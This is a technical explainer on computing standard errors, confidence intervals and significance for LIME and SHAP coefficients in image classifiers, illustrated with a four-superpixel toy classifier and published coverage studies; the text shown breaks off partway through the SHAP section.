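# Statistical confidence and significance of SHAP and LIME coefficients for image classifiers

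## How do LIME and SHAP score parts of an image?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are methods for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a probability for each class it has learned. To explain its prediction, both methods divide the photograph into regions and give each region a number, called its coefficient. A positive coefficient indicates that the region raised the probability of the class under study, and a negative one that it lowered it. LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP hide parts of the photograph, run the classifier on the altered copies and calculate the coefficients from its outputs, without looking inside the classifier.

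A photograph with 60 regions has about a billion billion combinations of hidden and visible regions, so the software normally tries a random sample of them. A second run draws another sample and returns somewhat different coefficients. The problem is similar to asking how far an opinion poll can stray from the views of the whole electorate, so standard errors, confidence intervals and significance tests can be used here too. They need some care, because the random sample is only one of several reasons why a coefficient could have come out differently.

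### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME on the premise that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one input, where a simple linear model, called the surrogate, can approximate it. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) counted 21,343 papers that had cited the original by January 2025. The software most people run differs from the 2016 description in several details. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the software's default procedure for images, which goes as follows.

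The software first divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels that it will keep or hide as units. The default algorithm, quickshift, treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and groups the points around where they are densest. The number of superpixels, d, averaged about 60 for the photographs in Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments.

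Next, the software randomly keeps or hides each superpixel, independently and with equal probability. It records these choices in a mask, a list of d zeros and ones in which 1 keeps a superpixel and 0 hides it. By default, the software fills each hidden superpixel with that superpixel's mean colour, but users can choose a fixed colour such as black instead. The result is a masked image, and the software makes n of them. The LIME documentation gives a default of n = 1,000, with the unaltered photograph as the first in the set. The software then runs the classifier on every image in the set and records the probability of the chosen class.

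Masked images that resemble the original count for more. If v is the share of superpixels that remain visible, the weight of a masked image is

weight = exp( −(1 − √v)² / (2 × bandwidth²) )

where the bandwidth, 0.25 by default, decides how fast a masked image loses weight as more of it disappears. The original photograph has weight 1. With half the superpixels visible the weight is 0.50, with a quarter visible 0.14, and with none visible 0.0003. These differences matter less than they seem to. In a photograph with 100 superpixels, the coin tosses hide between 40 and 60 of them about 96 per cent of the time, and over that range the weight falls only from 0.67 to 0.34. The "local" in LIME's name is therefore a loose description, since the classifier hardly ever processes an image with just a few patches missing.

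The last calculation is a weighted ridge regression. Write yᵢ for the classifier's output on masked image i, wᵢ for the weight of that image, and zᵢⱼ for the entry of its mask that belongs to superpixel j. The software looks for the intercept b₀ and the coefficients b₁ to b_d that make

Σᵢ wᵢ (yᵢ − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼ zᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ bⱼ²

as small as possible. The first term measures how badly the surrogate reproduces the classifier. The second is a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero, and its strength λ is 1, the default in scikit-learn's *Ridge*, the routine that LIME calls. With 1,000 masked images the penalty has little influence, and Garreau and Mardaoui leave it out of their analysis.

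The user usually sees the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients displayed on the photograph. The software also returns the intercept, the surrogate's prediction for the original photograph, and R², the share of the weighted variation in the outputs that the surrogate reproduces. The documentation lists no standard error among these results.

Ribeiro and colleagues did some of this differently in 2016. They chose the number of visible superpixels uniformly at random, then randomly chose which ones to show. They greyed out the rest, used the lasso to select at most K superpixels (ten in their image example), and fitted ordinary least squares to those. Each of these choices affects how much the coefficients vary, so a margin of error calculated for one version of LIME may not hold for another.

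As n grows, the coefficients approach fixed values. Garreau and Mardaoui proved this for any classifier with bounded outputs and derived an exact formula for those values. A coefficient's target value is this limit, which the method would return if it used every possible mask. The mask-sampling error is the difference between the target value and the coefficient from a single run.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. For images, the members are superpixels and the proceeds are the classifier's output.

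Suppose that all superpixels start out hidden and then appear one at a time, in some order. Each arrival changes the output by some amount, which is the marginal contribution of that superpixel. The amount depends on what is already visible: an ear may add little to a blank image and a great deal to an image that already contains a muzzle. The Shapley value of a superpixel is its average marginal contribution over all possible orders. If v(S) is the output when only the superpixels in the set S are visible, the Shapley value of superpixel i is

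φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of superpixels in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy all of the following conditions, which *Explaining by Removing* (2020) states for cooperative games. The values add up to the difference between the classifier's output on the full image and its output on the fully hidden one (efficiency). Two superpixels that always make the same contribution receive the same value (symmetry). A superpixel that never changes the output receives zero (dummy). When the outputs of two classifiers are added together, each superpixel's value is the sum of its values for the two classifiers (additivity).

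The formula runs over every subset of superpixels, which is out of reach for 60 of them. Lundberg and Lee's way round this, KernelSHAP, is a regression like LIME's with another set of weights. They proved that a linear surrogate, fitted without any penalty to all possible masks, has exactly the Shapley values as its coefficients if a mask with s visible superpixels has the weight

weight(s) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

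where C(d, s) is the number of masks with s visible superpixels. For s = 0 and s = d the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. In practice this amounts to two exact conditions: the surrogate must match the classifier on the fully hidden image and on the original photograph.

*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2021) analyses the sampled version in detail. In this version, the program draws n masks with probabilities proportional to these weights and fits the surrogate by least squares under the same two conditions. With 60 superpixels, about 22 per cent of the masks drawn keep or hide exactly one superpixel, whereas LIME's fair coin flips would practically never produce such a mask.

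The choice of replacement matters in SHAP as well. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the classifier's expected output given only the visible part of the image, which nobody can calculate exactly for photographs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three common definitions of v(S). The first fills the hidden part with a single fixed reference, as LIME does. The second fills it with material from a collection of background images and averages the outputs. The third averages the outputs over what could plausibly be there given the visible part, which requires a model of how images look. The second and third definitions agree only if the parts of an image are statistically independent, which they are not in photographs.

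KernelExplainer, the program that carries out KernelSHAP, uses 2d + 2,048 masks by default, according to the SHAP documentation, or 2,168 for 60 superpixels. Since version 0.47, it also selects ten features by default and sets the other coefficients to zero, so at least fifty of the 60 coefficients will be exactly zero because of this selection unless the user changes the setting. KernelExplainer does not segment images, but other packages add this step. DIANNA, an open-source explanation library, groups pixels by colour and position before it hides them. SHAP's *Image examples* mostly use the Partition explainer instead, which arranges pixels in nested blocks and keeps or hides whole blocks. Its coefficients are related to Shapley values but differ from the ones KernelSHAP estimates.

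### A classifier with four superpixels

An invented example makes all this concrete. The toy classifier works on a photograph with only four superpixels, A, B, C and D, and its output is

output = 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.10B + 0.60ABC

where each letter is 1 if the superpixel is visible and 0 if it is hidden. A and B each raise the probability somewhat on their own. The last term is an interaction, an effect that appears only when several superpixels are visible together: A, B and C jointly add 0.60, as the ears, eyes and muzzle of a dog might. D is background and has no effect. Since D is irrelevant, eight rows cover all sixteen masks.

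| Visible among A, B, C | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| A | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 |
| A, B | 0.40 |
| A, C | 0.30 |
| B, C | 0.20 |
| A, B, C | 1.00 |

Revealing A always raises the output by 0.20, and by a further 0.60 if B and C are already visible. In a random order, A is the last of A, B and C to be revealed one time in three, so its SHAP value is 0.20 + 0.60/3 = 0.40. The same calculation gives 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 for B, 0.20 for C and 0 for D. The four values add up to 0.90, the difference between the output for the full photograph (1.00) and the output for the fully hidden one (0.10).

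KernelSHAP gets these numbers from a weighted regression. With d = 4, masks that show one or three superpixels have weight 1/4 and masks that show two have weight 1/8. Scaled so that they add up to 1 over all the masks, these weights become 1/11 and 1/22. For each superpixel, take the output minus 0.10, set it to zero wherever that superpixel is hidden, and compute the weighted average over the masks. This gives 0.1773 for A, 0.1500 for B, 0.1227 for C and 0.0682 for D. In the regression equations, the difference between two superpixels' coefficients is the difference between their averages divided by 3/11, which is the probability that a given superpixel is visible (1/2) minus the probability that a given pair are both visible (5/22). A's coefficient is therefore 0.10 above B's, B's is 0.10 above C's, and C's is 0.20 above D's. The coefficients must also add up to 0.90, so they are 0.40,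 0.30, 0.20 and 0.

LIME's target values are easiest to calculate when there is no penalty and all masks have equal weight, as they do with a very large bandwidth. Garreau and Mardaoui showed that a coefficient is then twice the difference between the mean output with the superpixel visible and the overall mean output. The overall mean in the table is 0.325. The mean with A visible is 0.50, so A's target value is 2 × (0.50 − 0.325) = 0.35. The mean is 0.45 with B visible and 0.40 with C visible, so their target values are 0.25 and 0.15. With D visible, the mean is still 0.325, so D's target value is 0. The penalty would barely change these values. With 1,000 masked images, it shrinks A's from 0.35 to about 0.349.

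Both methods average the same marginal contributions but weight them differently. A can join eight different sets drawn from B, C and D. It adds 0.80 in the two cases where B and C are both present and 0.20 in the other six. LIME with equal weights takes the plain average, (6 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.80)/8 = 0.35, which is known in game theory as the Banzhaf value. SHAP gives more weight to sets that are nearly empty or nearly complete, so the two cases with B and C get a combined weight of 1/3 instead of 1/4, and A's score is 0.40. Without the interaction, both methods would return 0.20, 0.10, 0 and 0 for A, B, C and D.

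LIME's default bandwidth of 0.25 produces a different set of numbers, shown in the last column below. They come from applying Garreau and Mardaoui's general formula to the toy classifier.

| Superpixel | SHAP | LIME, equal weights | LIME, bandwidth 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The coefficients of A, B and C rise because the weights favour images in which most superpixels are visible, where the interaction occurs more often. D's target value is 0.013 even though the classifier ignores D completely. No linear surrogate can reproduce the interaction, and when the weights are unequal, the surrogate fits slightly better if D absorbs a little of the misfit, the part of the output that no linear formula can reproduce. A nonzero target value therefore doesn't prove that the classifier uses a superpixel.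 *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) describes LIME's exponential weights as harder to characterise analytically than the Shapley or Banzhaf weights. The worked examples from here on use equal weights unless stated otherwise.

Lundberg and Lee argue for SHAP because, in their view, LIME's weights are a rule of thumb and its coefficients need not add up to the prediction. In the toy example, the equal-weight surrogate has an intercept of −0.05, so it predicts −0.05 + 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.70 for the full photograph, while the classifier's output is 1.00. Its R² is also about 0.70. SHAP's surrogate is linear too and cannot reproduce the interaction either; it matches the full photograph only because the regression forces it to. *Explaining by Removing* points out an advantage of the Banzhaf value: if two superpixels merge into one, the merged superpixel receives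 the sum of their values. Which property matters more seems to depend on what the explanation is for. Confidence intervals for a LIME coefficient and a SHAP value are intervals for different quantities, so they can fail to overlap without either being wrong.

### Standard errors, intervals and p-values

With four superpixels, one can run all sixteen masks, which leaves no mask-sampling error. But suppose someone treats the toy classifier like a real one, draws 100 random masks, fits LIME with equal weights and gets a coefficient of 0.33 for A. A second run might give 0.37 and a third 0.34. The standard error is the estimated standard deviation of the coefficient over many such runs, which is about 0.03 here. One can estimate it from a single run using the regression formulas.

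The usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 0.27 to 0.39. If many people each drew their own 100 masks and calculated their own interval, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the target value. Saying that the target value has a 95 per cent probability of lying between 0.27 and 0.39 would instead require a credible interval, which depends on a Bayesian model and its assumptions.

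Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the target value over many repeated runs, and it shows whether a procedure's intervals are as reliable as stated. The toy classifier suits such experiments because its target values are known exactly. If only 80 out of 100 nominal 95 per cent intervals for A contained its target value of 0.35, the intervals would be too narrow. Nobody knows the exact target values for a real photograph with 60 superpixels, so researchers first have to approximate them with a very long run.

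Significance tests start from a null hypothesis, usually that the target value is zero. The p-value is the probability that a run would give a coefficient at least as far from zero as the one observed if that hypothesis were true. Suppose the same run gives D a coefficient of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.03. The coefficient is 1.33 standard errors from zero and the p-value is about 0.18, which is weak evidence that D's target value differs from zero. A's coefficient of 0.33 is eleven standard errors from zero, and its p-value is negligible. A small p-value does not imply a large coefficient, because with enough masks even a coefficient of 0.001 becomes statistically significant.

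### Why a coefficient could have come out differently

The standard error above measures only the variation that comes from drawing different random masks. Knab and colleagues list instability as one of LIME's five main problems and name several causes, including the sampling, the way the image is altered and the model itself. They add that a user who finds an explanation unstable cannot tell which part of the process caused it. For an image classifier, it helps to distinguish four causes.

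The random masks are the easiest source of error to deal with. Ribeiro and colleagues described their method in 2016 as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the weights. The weights may help where the classifier behaves more linearly close to the original photograph, but they also leave fewer masked images with much influence on the fit. Using more masks reliably reduces mask-sampling error, and the error would disappear if the program could use all of them. Fixing the seed of the random number generator does not reduce the error, because the program then returns the same coefficients, with the same error, every time.

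The user chooses the segmentation and replacement before drawing any masks, and these choices change the target values themselves. Suppose that superpixel C in the toy photograph is so uniform that replacing it with its mean colour leaves it looking the same. Hiding C then has no effect, so the output becomes 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.10B + 0.60AB and the SHAP values become 0.50, 0.40, 0 and 0, even though the photograph and classifier are the same as before. Drawing more masks would only estimate these new values more precisely.

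Training the network again on the same data would also normally produce a somewhat different classifier, because training starts from random settings and presents the images in random order. A second run might have produced 0.10 + 0.25A + 0.05B + 0.60ABC. This classifier still gives the full photograph a probability of 1.00, but the SHAP values of A and B are now 0.45 and 0.25. An interval calculated from the first network's masks does not account for this variation between training runs.

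Finally, the training data are a sample. A network trained on a different sample of images might rely on different parts of the picture. This variation matters to someone who wants to know what classifiers of a certain kind tend to use when they recognise dogs. For someone checking one finished network before using it, the network is fixed, so its training data and random starting point are not sources of error in the coefficients.

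Because of these different sources, "sample size" is ambiguous in this field. It can mean the number of masked images (n), the number of background images from which some versions of SHAP draw their replacements, or the number of training images. The SHAP documentation has separate settings for masks and background images, and the number of images the classifier must process is the product of the two. A single explanation with 2,168 masks and 50 background images therefore requires it to process 108,400 images. All of these images go through the same trained network. If that network was trained on 500 photographs, the coefficients still depend on those 500, however narrow the confidence intervals become.

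## How is a confidence interval for a LIME coefficient computed?

Computing a confidence interval for a LIME coefficient requires the coefficient's standard error, which LIME's software does not return. A user can save the masks, weights and classifier outputs and pass them to an ordinary regression program, which reports a standard error and a p-value for each superpixel. However, these values rely on an assumption that LIME's data do not meet.

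### Residuals without noise

Textbook regression assumes that repeated measurements under identical conditions differ because of noise, and the standard error describes how far the coefficients would move if that noise were different. A trained classifier has no such noise because it returns the same probability every time it processes the same masked image, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. The residuals, which are the gaps between the classifier's outputs and the surrogate's predictions, therefore come entirely from the surrogate's failure to match the classifier.

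For the toy classifier, the surrogate fitted to every mask with equal weights is −0.05 + 0.35A + 0.25B + 0.15C. Its misfit, the classifier's output minus the surrogate, depends only on how many of A, B and C are visible.

| Visible among A, B, C | Share of masks | Misfit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/8 | 0.15 |
| one | 3/8 | 0 |
| two | 3/8 | −0.15 |
| all three | 1/8 | 0.30 |

The misfit averages zero, and its variance is (0.15² + 3 × 0.15² + 0.30²)/8 = 0.0225. It is fixed for each mask, not random. When all three superpixels are visible, the model's output is always 0.30 above the surrogate's prediction.

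The coefficients still vary between runs because the masks do. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) illustrate this in *Models as Approximations, Part I* with points that lie exactly on a smooth curve. A line fitted to five of the points differs from a line fitted to another five, even though the points contain no noise. If the points lay on a straight line, every selection would give the same fit. Likewise, the toy classifier would be exactly linear without its interaction, and any set of masks large enough to determine the intercept and four coefficients would give their exact values.

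The standard formula treats the masks as fixed and assumes that the noise in the outputs would differ if the procedure were repeated. With LIME, repeating the procedure on the same masks would give the same outputs and the same coefficients. Standard errors and p-values for LIME therefore have to be based on how the coefficients vary when new masks are drawn.

The printed standard error can still be right for repetition with new masks, but only under certain conditions. For superpixel j, let r be the part of its mask entry that a linear combination of the other entries cannot predict, and let δ be the misfit. For equal weights and large n, Buja and colleagues' results give

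actual variance = mean(δ²r²) / [ n × mean(r²)² ]

printed variance = mean(δ²) / [ n × mean(r²) ]

The two agree if the size of the misfit is unrelated to r². The printed figure is too small if the misfit tends to be large where r² is large, and too large if the misfit tends to be small there.

LIME's coin tosses make r equal to +½ or −½, so r² is always ¼ and the formulas agree. Each coefficient has variance 0.0225/(0.25n), so its standard error is 0.3/√n. With 100 masks, the standard error is 0.030 and the interval for A extends 0.059 to either side. With 1,000 masks, these fall to 0.0095 and 0.019. D has the same standard error as A even though the classifier ignores it. In some samples, D happens to be visible slightly more often when A, B and C are all visible, and the regression then attributes part of their interaction to D.

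The agreement does not hold for comparisons between superpixels. A sample with unusually many masks that show A, B and C together raises both A's and B's coefficients, so their errors partly cancel in the difference. With 100 masks, the standard error of the difference is 0.030. The standard formula assumes the errors are uncorrelated and gives 0.042, which makes the interval about 40 per cent too wide.

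Discrepancies can be larger in other regressions. In data on homelessness from 505 census tracts in Los Angeles, Buja and colleagues found correct standard errors between 0.58 and 1.84 times the conventional ones. *Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from 10,000 arrest records in which correction raised one variable's p-value from 0.001 to 0.19. Neither example involves images, but both show that a conventional p-value can mislead even with plenty of data.

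### The robust variance formula

The usual correction is the "sandwich" estimator, which the econometrician Halbert White published in 1980. It is known for handling noise of unequal size, but LIME needs it because it also remains valid when the true relationship is not linear, a less familiar result of White's that Buja and colleagues stress.

Let xᵢ be a column containing a 1 for the intercept followed by the d entries of mask i, and let eᵢ be the residual for that mask. With LIME's weights wᵢ, the estimated covariance matrix of the coefficients is

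V = M⁻¹ [ Σᵢ wᵢ² eᵢ² xᵢxᵢᵀ ] M⁻¹, where M = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ

This formula is called a sandwich estimator because the sum sits between two copies of M⁻¹. The standard error of a coefficient is the square root of its diagonal entry in V. The formula pairs each residual with its own mask, so it accounts for any relationship between the size of the residuals and which superpixels are visible. It requires no further runs of the classifier.

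The estimate is accurate only when n is large compared with d. The residuals are smaller than the true misfit because the regression chooses the coefficients to fit those particular masks. A simple correction multiplies V by n/(n − d − 1), which raises the standard error by 3 per cent for 60 superpixels and 1,000 masks, and by about 13 per cent for 20 superpixels and 100 masks. Buja and colleagues also describe refinements that adjust each residual separately or leave out one observation at a time.

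### Proximity weights and the ridge penalty

LIME's weights cause trouble in standard regression software, which interprets them differently. According to its documentation, the Python statistics library statsmodels treats the weights in a weighted regression as proportional to the inverse of each observation's variance, so an observation with half the weight has twice the noise variance. LIME gives a masked image a low weight because it differs a great deal from the original photograph, which implies nothing about how badly the surrogate will fit it. The results table in statsmodels' *Weighted Least Squares* example lists the covariance type as "nonrobust", so a user has to request the sandwich version.

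For the toy classifier with the default bandwidth of 0.25, the standard error that the software would print for A approaches 0.34/√n, while the sandwich formula gives 0.38/√n. The printed interval is therefore about 10 per cent too narrow, and a nominal 95 per cent interval would contain the target value in roughly 92 per cent of runs.

Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size, which is commonly measured as (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². For the toy classifier, 1,000 masks are equivalent to about 720 equally weighted ones. For a photograph with 60 superpixels, the loss is only about 4 per cent, because nearly all masks hide close to half the image and so have similar weights. A smaller bandwidth would increase the loss.

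The ridge penalty moves the centre of the interval. With equal weights and 100 masks, it shrinks the toy classifier's coefficient for A from 0.35 to about 0.337 on average. That shift is nearly half a standard error, enough to lower the coverage of a 95 per cent interval to between 92 and 93 per cent. With 1,000 masks, the shift hardly matters. Adding the penalty to M in the sandwich formula (leaving out the intercept) gives the right spread around the shrunken value but does not remove the shift. Refitting without the penalty is simpler if there are many more masks than superpixels.

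Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, attribute LIME's instability mainly to the combination of small weights and the penalty. If nearly all the weights are close to zero, the squared errors contribute almost nothing to the total that LIME minimises, so the penalty dominates and drives the coefficients towards zero. They tested this on one image from each of 100 ImageNet classes, using ten random seeds. With over 2,000 masks and a bandwidth of 0.25, the top 20 superpixels from two runs had an average Jaccard index (the number of shared members divided by the number that appear in either set) of about 0.4, which corresponds to 11 or 12 shared superpixels. Removing the weights made LIME more stable, and removing the penalty helped a little.

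These results may not apply to the software most people use. The weight formula in *GLIME* depends on the number of hidden superpixels and gives a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰ to a half-hidden image with 20 superpixels. The default formula that Garreau and Mardaoui describe depends on the share of the image still visible and gives the same image a weight of 0.50. With that default, 60 superpixels and 1,000 masks, the penalty should shrink coefficients by less than 1 per cent. Anyone relying on a published stability figure for LIME therefore needs to know which weight formula it is based on.

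### Repeated runs and the bootstrap

The most direct way to find a standard error is to run LIME several times and compute the standard deviation of each coefficient across runs. Each run needs a new value of *random_state*, the setting that controls the random numbers in LIME's software. The segmentation has to stay the same so that each coefficient belongs to the same superpixel in every run. This approach requires no assumptions about the misfit. It also includes the variation from any other random step, such as the selection of a few superpixels before the final fit.

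Repeated runs take a lot of computation, however. Ten runs with 1,000 masks each require the classifier to process 10,000 images, and a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is still imprecise. The true value could plausibly be from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. *Green LIME* (2025) objects to repeated runs because of the energy and computing time they use, and points out that some applications need an explanation immediately after the prediction. Anyone who does ten runs should at least report their average. For the toy classifier with equal weights, the average has a standard error of 0.003, compared with 0.0095 for a single run.

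Many studies run LIME repeatedly but, instead of calculating standard errors, measure how similarly the runs rank the superpixels. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) defines consistency as the average Spearman rank correlation between pairs of runs with the same segmentation. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) computed ten explanations for each of 100 images and compared the rankings of the ten superpixels with the largest average coefficients in absolute terms. LIME's average Kendall's W was 0.889, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). LILI and LIME-G, two variants that fill hidden regions by inpainting, averaged 0.852 and 0.723.

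Agreement of this kind is useful to someone who only wants to know which superpixels rank highest, but it does not give the width of a confidence interval. With 100 masks, the toy classifier's A would rank above B in practically every run, because their target values differ by more than three standard errors of the difference, yet A's coefficient would still be uncertain by ±0.06. Conversely, thirty irrelevant superpixels in a photograph would appear in a new order every time, even if all thirty coefficients were accurate to three decimal places.

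The bootstrap approximates repeated runs of LIME without running the classifier again. A program draws n masks with replacement from the n already processed, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each mask keeps its output and weight. The program then refits the surrogate, repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times, and takes the standard deviation of each coefficient across the refits. Berk and colleagues note that the results converge to those of the sandwich formula as n grows and are usually close to them in finite samples. The bootstrap also lets one plot the resampled coefficients to check whether they follow the bell curve assumed by the factor 1.96.

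Another version of the bootstrap keeps the masks fixed and shuffles the residuals among them. Berk and colleagues call it inappropriate when the linear model is only an approximation, as it is in LIME. In the toy example, for instance, shuffling could give an image that shows only D the residual of 0.30 that belongs to images with A, B and C all visible. Resampling whole masks can also fail if n is barely larger than d. A bootstrap sample from 100 masks contains only about 63 different ones, hardly enough to estimate 60 coefficients and an intercept.

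### The stability indices of Visani and colleagues

In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) combine repeated runs with regression formulas and propose two indices that range from 0 to 100.

The Variables Stability Index applies when LIME keeps only some of the features. It is the percentage of selected features that two runs have in common, averaged over all pairs of runs. If the surrogate keeps every superpixel, the index is always 100, so for images it makes more sense to compute it on the five superpixels shown to the user.

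The Coefficients Stability Index compares the sizes of LIME coefficients across runs. It calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for each feature's coefficient in every run, finds the share of pairs of intervals that overlap for each feature, and averages these shares over the features. Visani and colleagues first wanted to test whether two runs had equal coefficients, but they found that the ridge penalty prevented this, because the expected value of a penalised coefficient depends on which points the run draws. They used overlapping intervals instead, although these also have weaknesses as a test.

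Their intervals use the variance

σ² (ZᵀWZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀWZ (ZᵀWZ + λI)⁻¹

where Z contains the sampled points, one per row, W has the weights on its diagonal, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the estimated error variance. This has the shape of a sandwich without the robust filling. A single σ² stands in for all the squared residuals, on the assumption that the errors are independent, normally distributed noise. For LIME on images, the formula therefore has the same defect as the output of standard regression software.

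The second index can reveal intervals that are too narrow, but a value near 100 does not indicate that the coefficients are precise. If the standard errors are correct, the intervals from two independent runs overlap about 99 times out of 100, whether the runs used 100 masks or 100,000. Using fewer masks makes the coefficients vary more between runs, but it also widens the intervals.

Visani and colleagues tested the indices on loan applications from several Italian financial institutions, with ten runs and seven features per explanation. The indices distinguished a stable choice of settings from one with an unsuitable bandwidth and penalty. They expect the approach to work for images as long as the surrogate is a ridge regression, but they did not test it on any.

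### BayesLIME

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, take a Bayesian route. Their method, BayesLIME, returns a credible interval with each coefficient after a single run, and BayesSHAP does the same with KernelSHAP's weights. Both treat the classifier's output for a mask z as

y = bᵀz + ε, with ε ~ Normal(0, σ²/w(z))

where b holds the coefficients and w(z) is the weight of the mask. Before any data come in, the coefficients follow a normal distribution around zero with variance σ², and σ² follows a scaled inverse chi-squared distribution. That second distribution has two settings: n₀, which acts like a number of earlier observations, and σ₀², the error variance those observations would suggest. Slack and colleagues set both to tiny values, so that the data determine σ² almost entirely.

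These choices lead to exact formulas. Given σ², the posterior distribution of the coefficients (their distribution after taking the outputs into account) is normal with

mean b̂ = V ZᵀWy and covariance σ²V, where V = (ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹

Here y is the list of outputs, and Z, W and I have the same meaning as before. The mean b̂ is the ordinary ridge solution with a penalty of 1, so BayesLIME keeps LIME's coefficients and adds intervals around them. The posterior distribution of σ² is centred near

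s² = [ Σᵢ wᵢ (yᵢ − b̂ᵀzᵢ)² + b̂ᵀb̂ ] / n

which is roughly the average weighted squared residual. The program draws repeatedly from the two distributions and reads off the range that contains 95 per cent of the draws for each coefficient. In the toy example with equal weights and an intercept added to the model, s² approaches 0.0225 and the diagonal entries of V approach 4/n. The posterior standard deviation of a coefficient is then 0.3/√n, the same as the standard error above.

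BayesLIME reports two uncertainties. The first is in the coefficients and shrinks to zero as the number of masks grows. Slack and colleagues use it to predict how many more masks a user needs for an interval of a chosen width. The second is in the error term ε, which represents the mismatch between the surrogate and the classifier. It levels off at the size of that mismatch, a standard deviation of 0.15 for the toy classifier, and more masks will not reduce it further. Slack and colleagues express it as P(ε = 0), the error's probability density at zero, which is higher for better fits. Because this is a density, not a probability, it can exceed 1, and it would be about 2.7 for the toy classifier.

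Distinguishing the two is useful because a user could otherwise take a narrow interval as evidence that the linear surrogate describes the classifier well. The probability attached to the interval is more doubtful, because it assumes, as the regression software does, that the misfit behaves like random noise whose variance is inversely proportional to the mask's weight. This assumption is false for LIME. The intervals may still be about the right width, but experiments are needed to check this.

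### How often BayesLIME's intervals contain the target value

Slack and colleagues ran such a test by computing 95 per cent credible intervals from 100 masks and counting how often these contained the coefficient from a run with 10,000 masks. For photographs, they used the convolutional network VGG16 and 100 ImageNet images from four classes. They divided each image into 20 superpixels.

| ImageNet class | BayesLIME coverage | BayesSHAP coverage |
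|---|---|---|
| Corn | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Broccoli | 91.4% | 89.2% |
| French bulldog | 94.8% | 89.9% |
| Scuba diver | 92.4% | 94.6% |

For a small two-layer network tested on the handwritten digits 1 to 7 from MNIST, coverage ranged from 95.2 to 97.2 per cent for BayesLIME and from 90.1 to 98.4 per cent for BayesSHAP.

These are good results for intervals based on only 100 masks. Coverage on ImageNet may fall slightly short because the formula for s² divides by n, without allowing for the 20 coefficients fitted to the same data. With 100 masks, this makes the intervals about 11 per cent too narrow, which alone would reduce coverage to around 92 per cent. The problem should disappear with 1,000 masks. The choice of divisor does not explain why coverage on MNIST was slightly above 95 per cent, so other departures from the model probably affect coverage too.

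The choice of prior can distort coverage more. On images of the digit 4, a strong prior belief that the misfit was close to zero reduced coverage to 72.2 per cent. A strong prior belief that the misfit was large made the intervals so wide that coverage rose to 100 per cent. With the nearly uninformative prior that Slack and colleagues recommend, coverage was 95.7 per cent.

The 10,000-mask run used the same network, segmentation and replacement as the 100-mask run, so the test checks only mask-sampling error. The longer run's own mask-sampling error was about a tenth as large, which is small enough for it to serve as the truth. If a different segmentation would have halved the coefficient for a French bulldog's face, neither run would have shown it, and coverage would still have been about 95 per cent. The figures are also specific to 20 superpixels and to networks that are now dated. The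 2026 studies of repeated LIME runs described above measured how well rankings agreed, so their results cannot confirm or update these figures.

Slack and colleagues also ran a user study with 31 students and researchers with a background in computer science. They chose 15 MNIST images that the network had classified correctly and generated explanations using from about 3 to about 3,000 masks. For each image they kept the LIME explanation with the best fidelity score and the BayesLIME explanation with the highest P(ε = 0). They then hid the parts of the digit that each explanation ranked as most important and asked participants to guess the digit. Hiding the parts ranked highest by a better explanation should make the digit harder to recognise and lead to more wrong guesses. Participants were wrong 25.7 per cent of the time with LIME and 30.7 per cent with BayesLIME.

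The standard error of 0.003 that Slack and colleagues report for both rates is inconsistent with their one-tailed p-value of 0.028 for the difference. With standard errors that small, the difference would be more than ten standard errors from zero and the p-value would be close to zero. The p-value is closer to what one would expect if each participant had judged all 15 images under both methods, so the standard error is probably wrong. If so, the study is modest evidence that P(ε = 0) is a better guide than LIME's fidelity score for choosing among explanations of handwritten digits. Participants never saw a credible interval, so the study did not test whether intervals help people interpret an explanation or judge how far to trust it.

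## How is a confidence interval for a SHAP value computed?

Several programs calculate SHAP values, but they randomly sample different things, so each needs its own standard error. The simplest does not use regression.

### Averaging over random orders

Permutation sampling reveals the superpixels in m random orders and averages each one's marginal contributions. Its standard error is the textbook one for an average:

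standard error = s / √m

where s is the standard deviation of the superpixel's m contributions. The confidence interval then follows as it does for LIME.

In the toy classifier, A contributes 0.80 if it appears after both B and C, which happens in a third of all orders, and 0.20 otherwise. The mean is 0.40 and the variance is 0.60² × 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.08, so the standard error is 0.28/√m. B and C have the same variance because each also gains the extra 0.60 when it is the last of the three to appear. D contributes nothing in any order, so its estimated coefficient is exactly zero after a single order.

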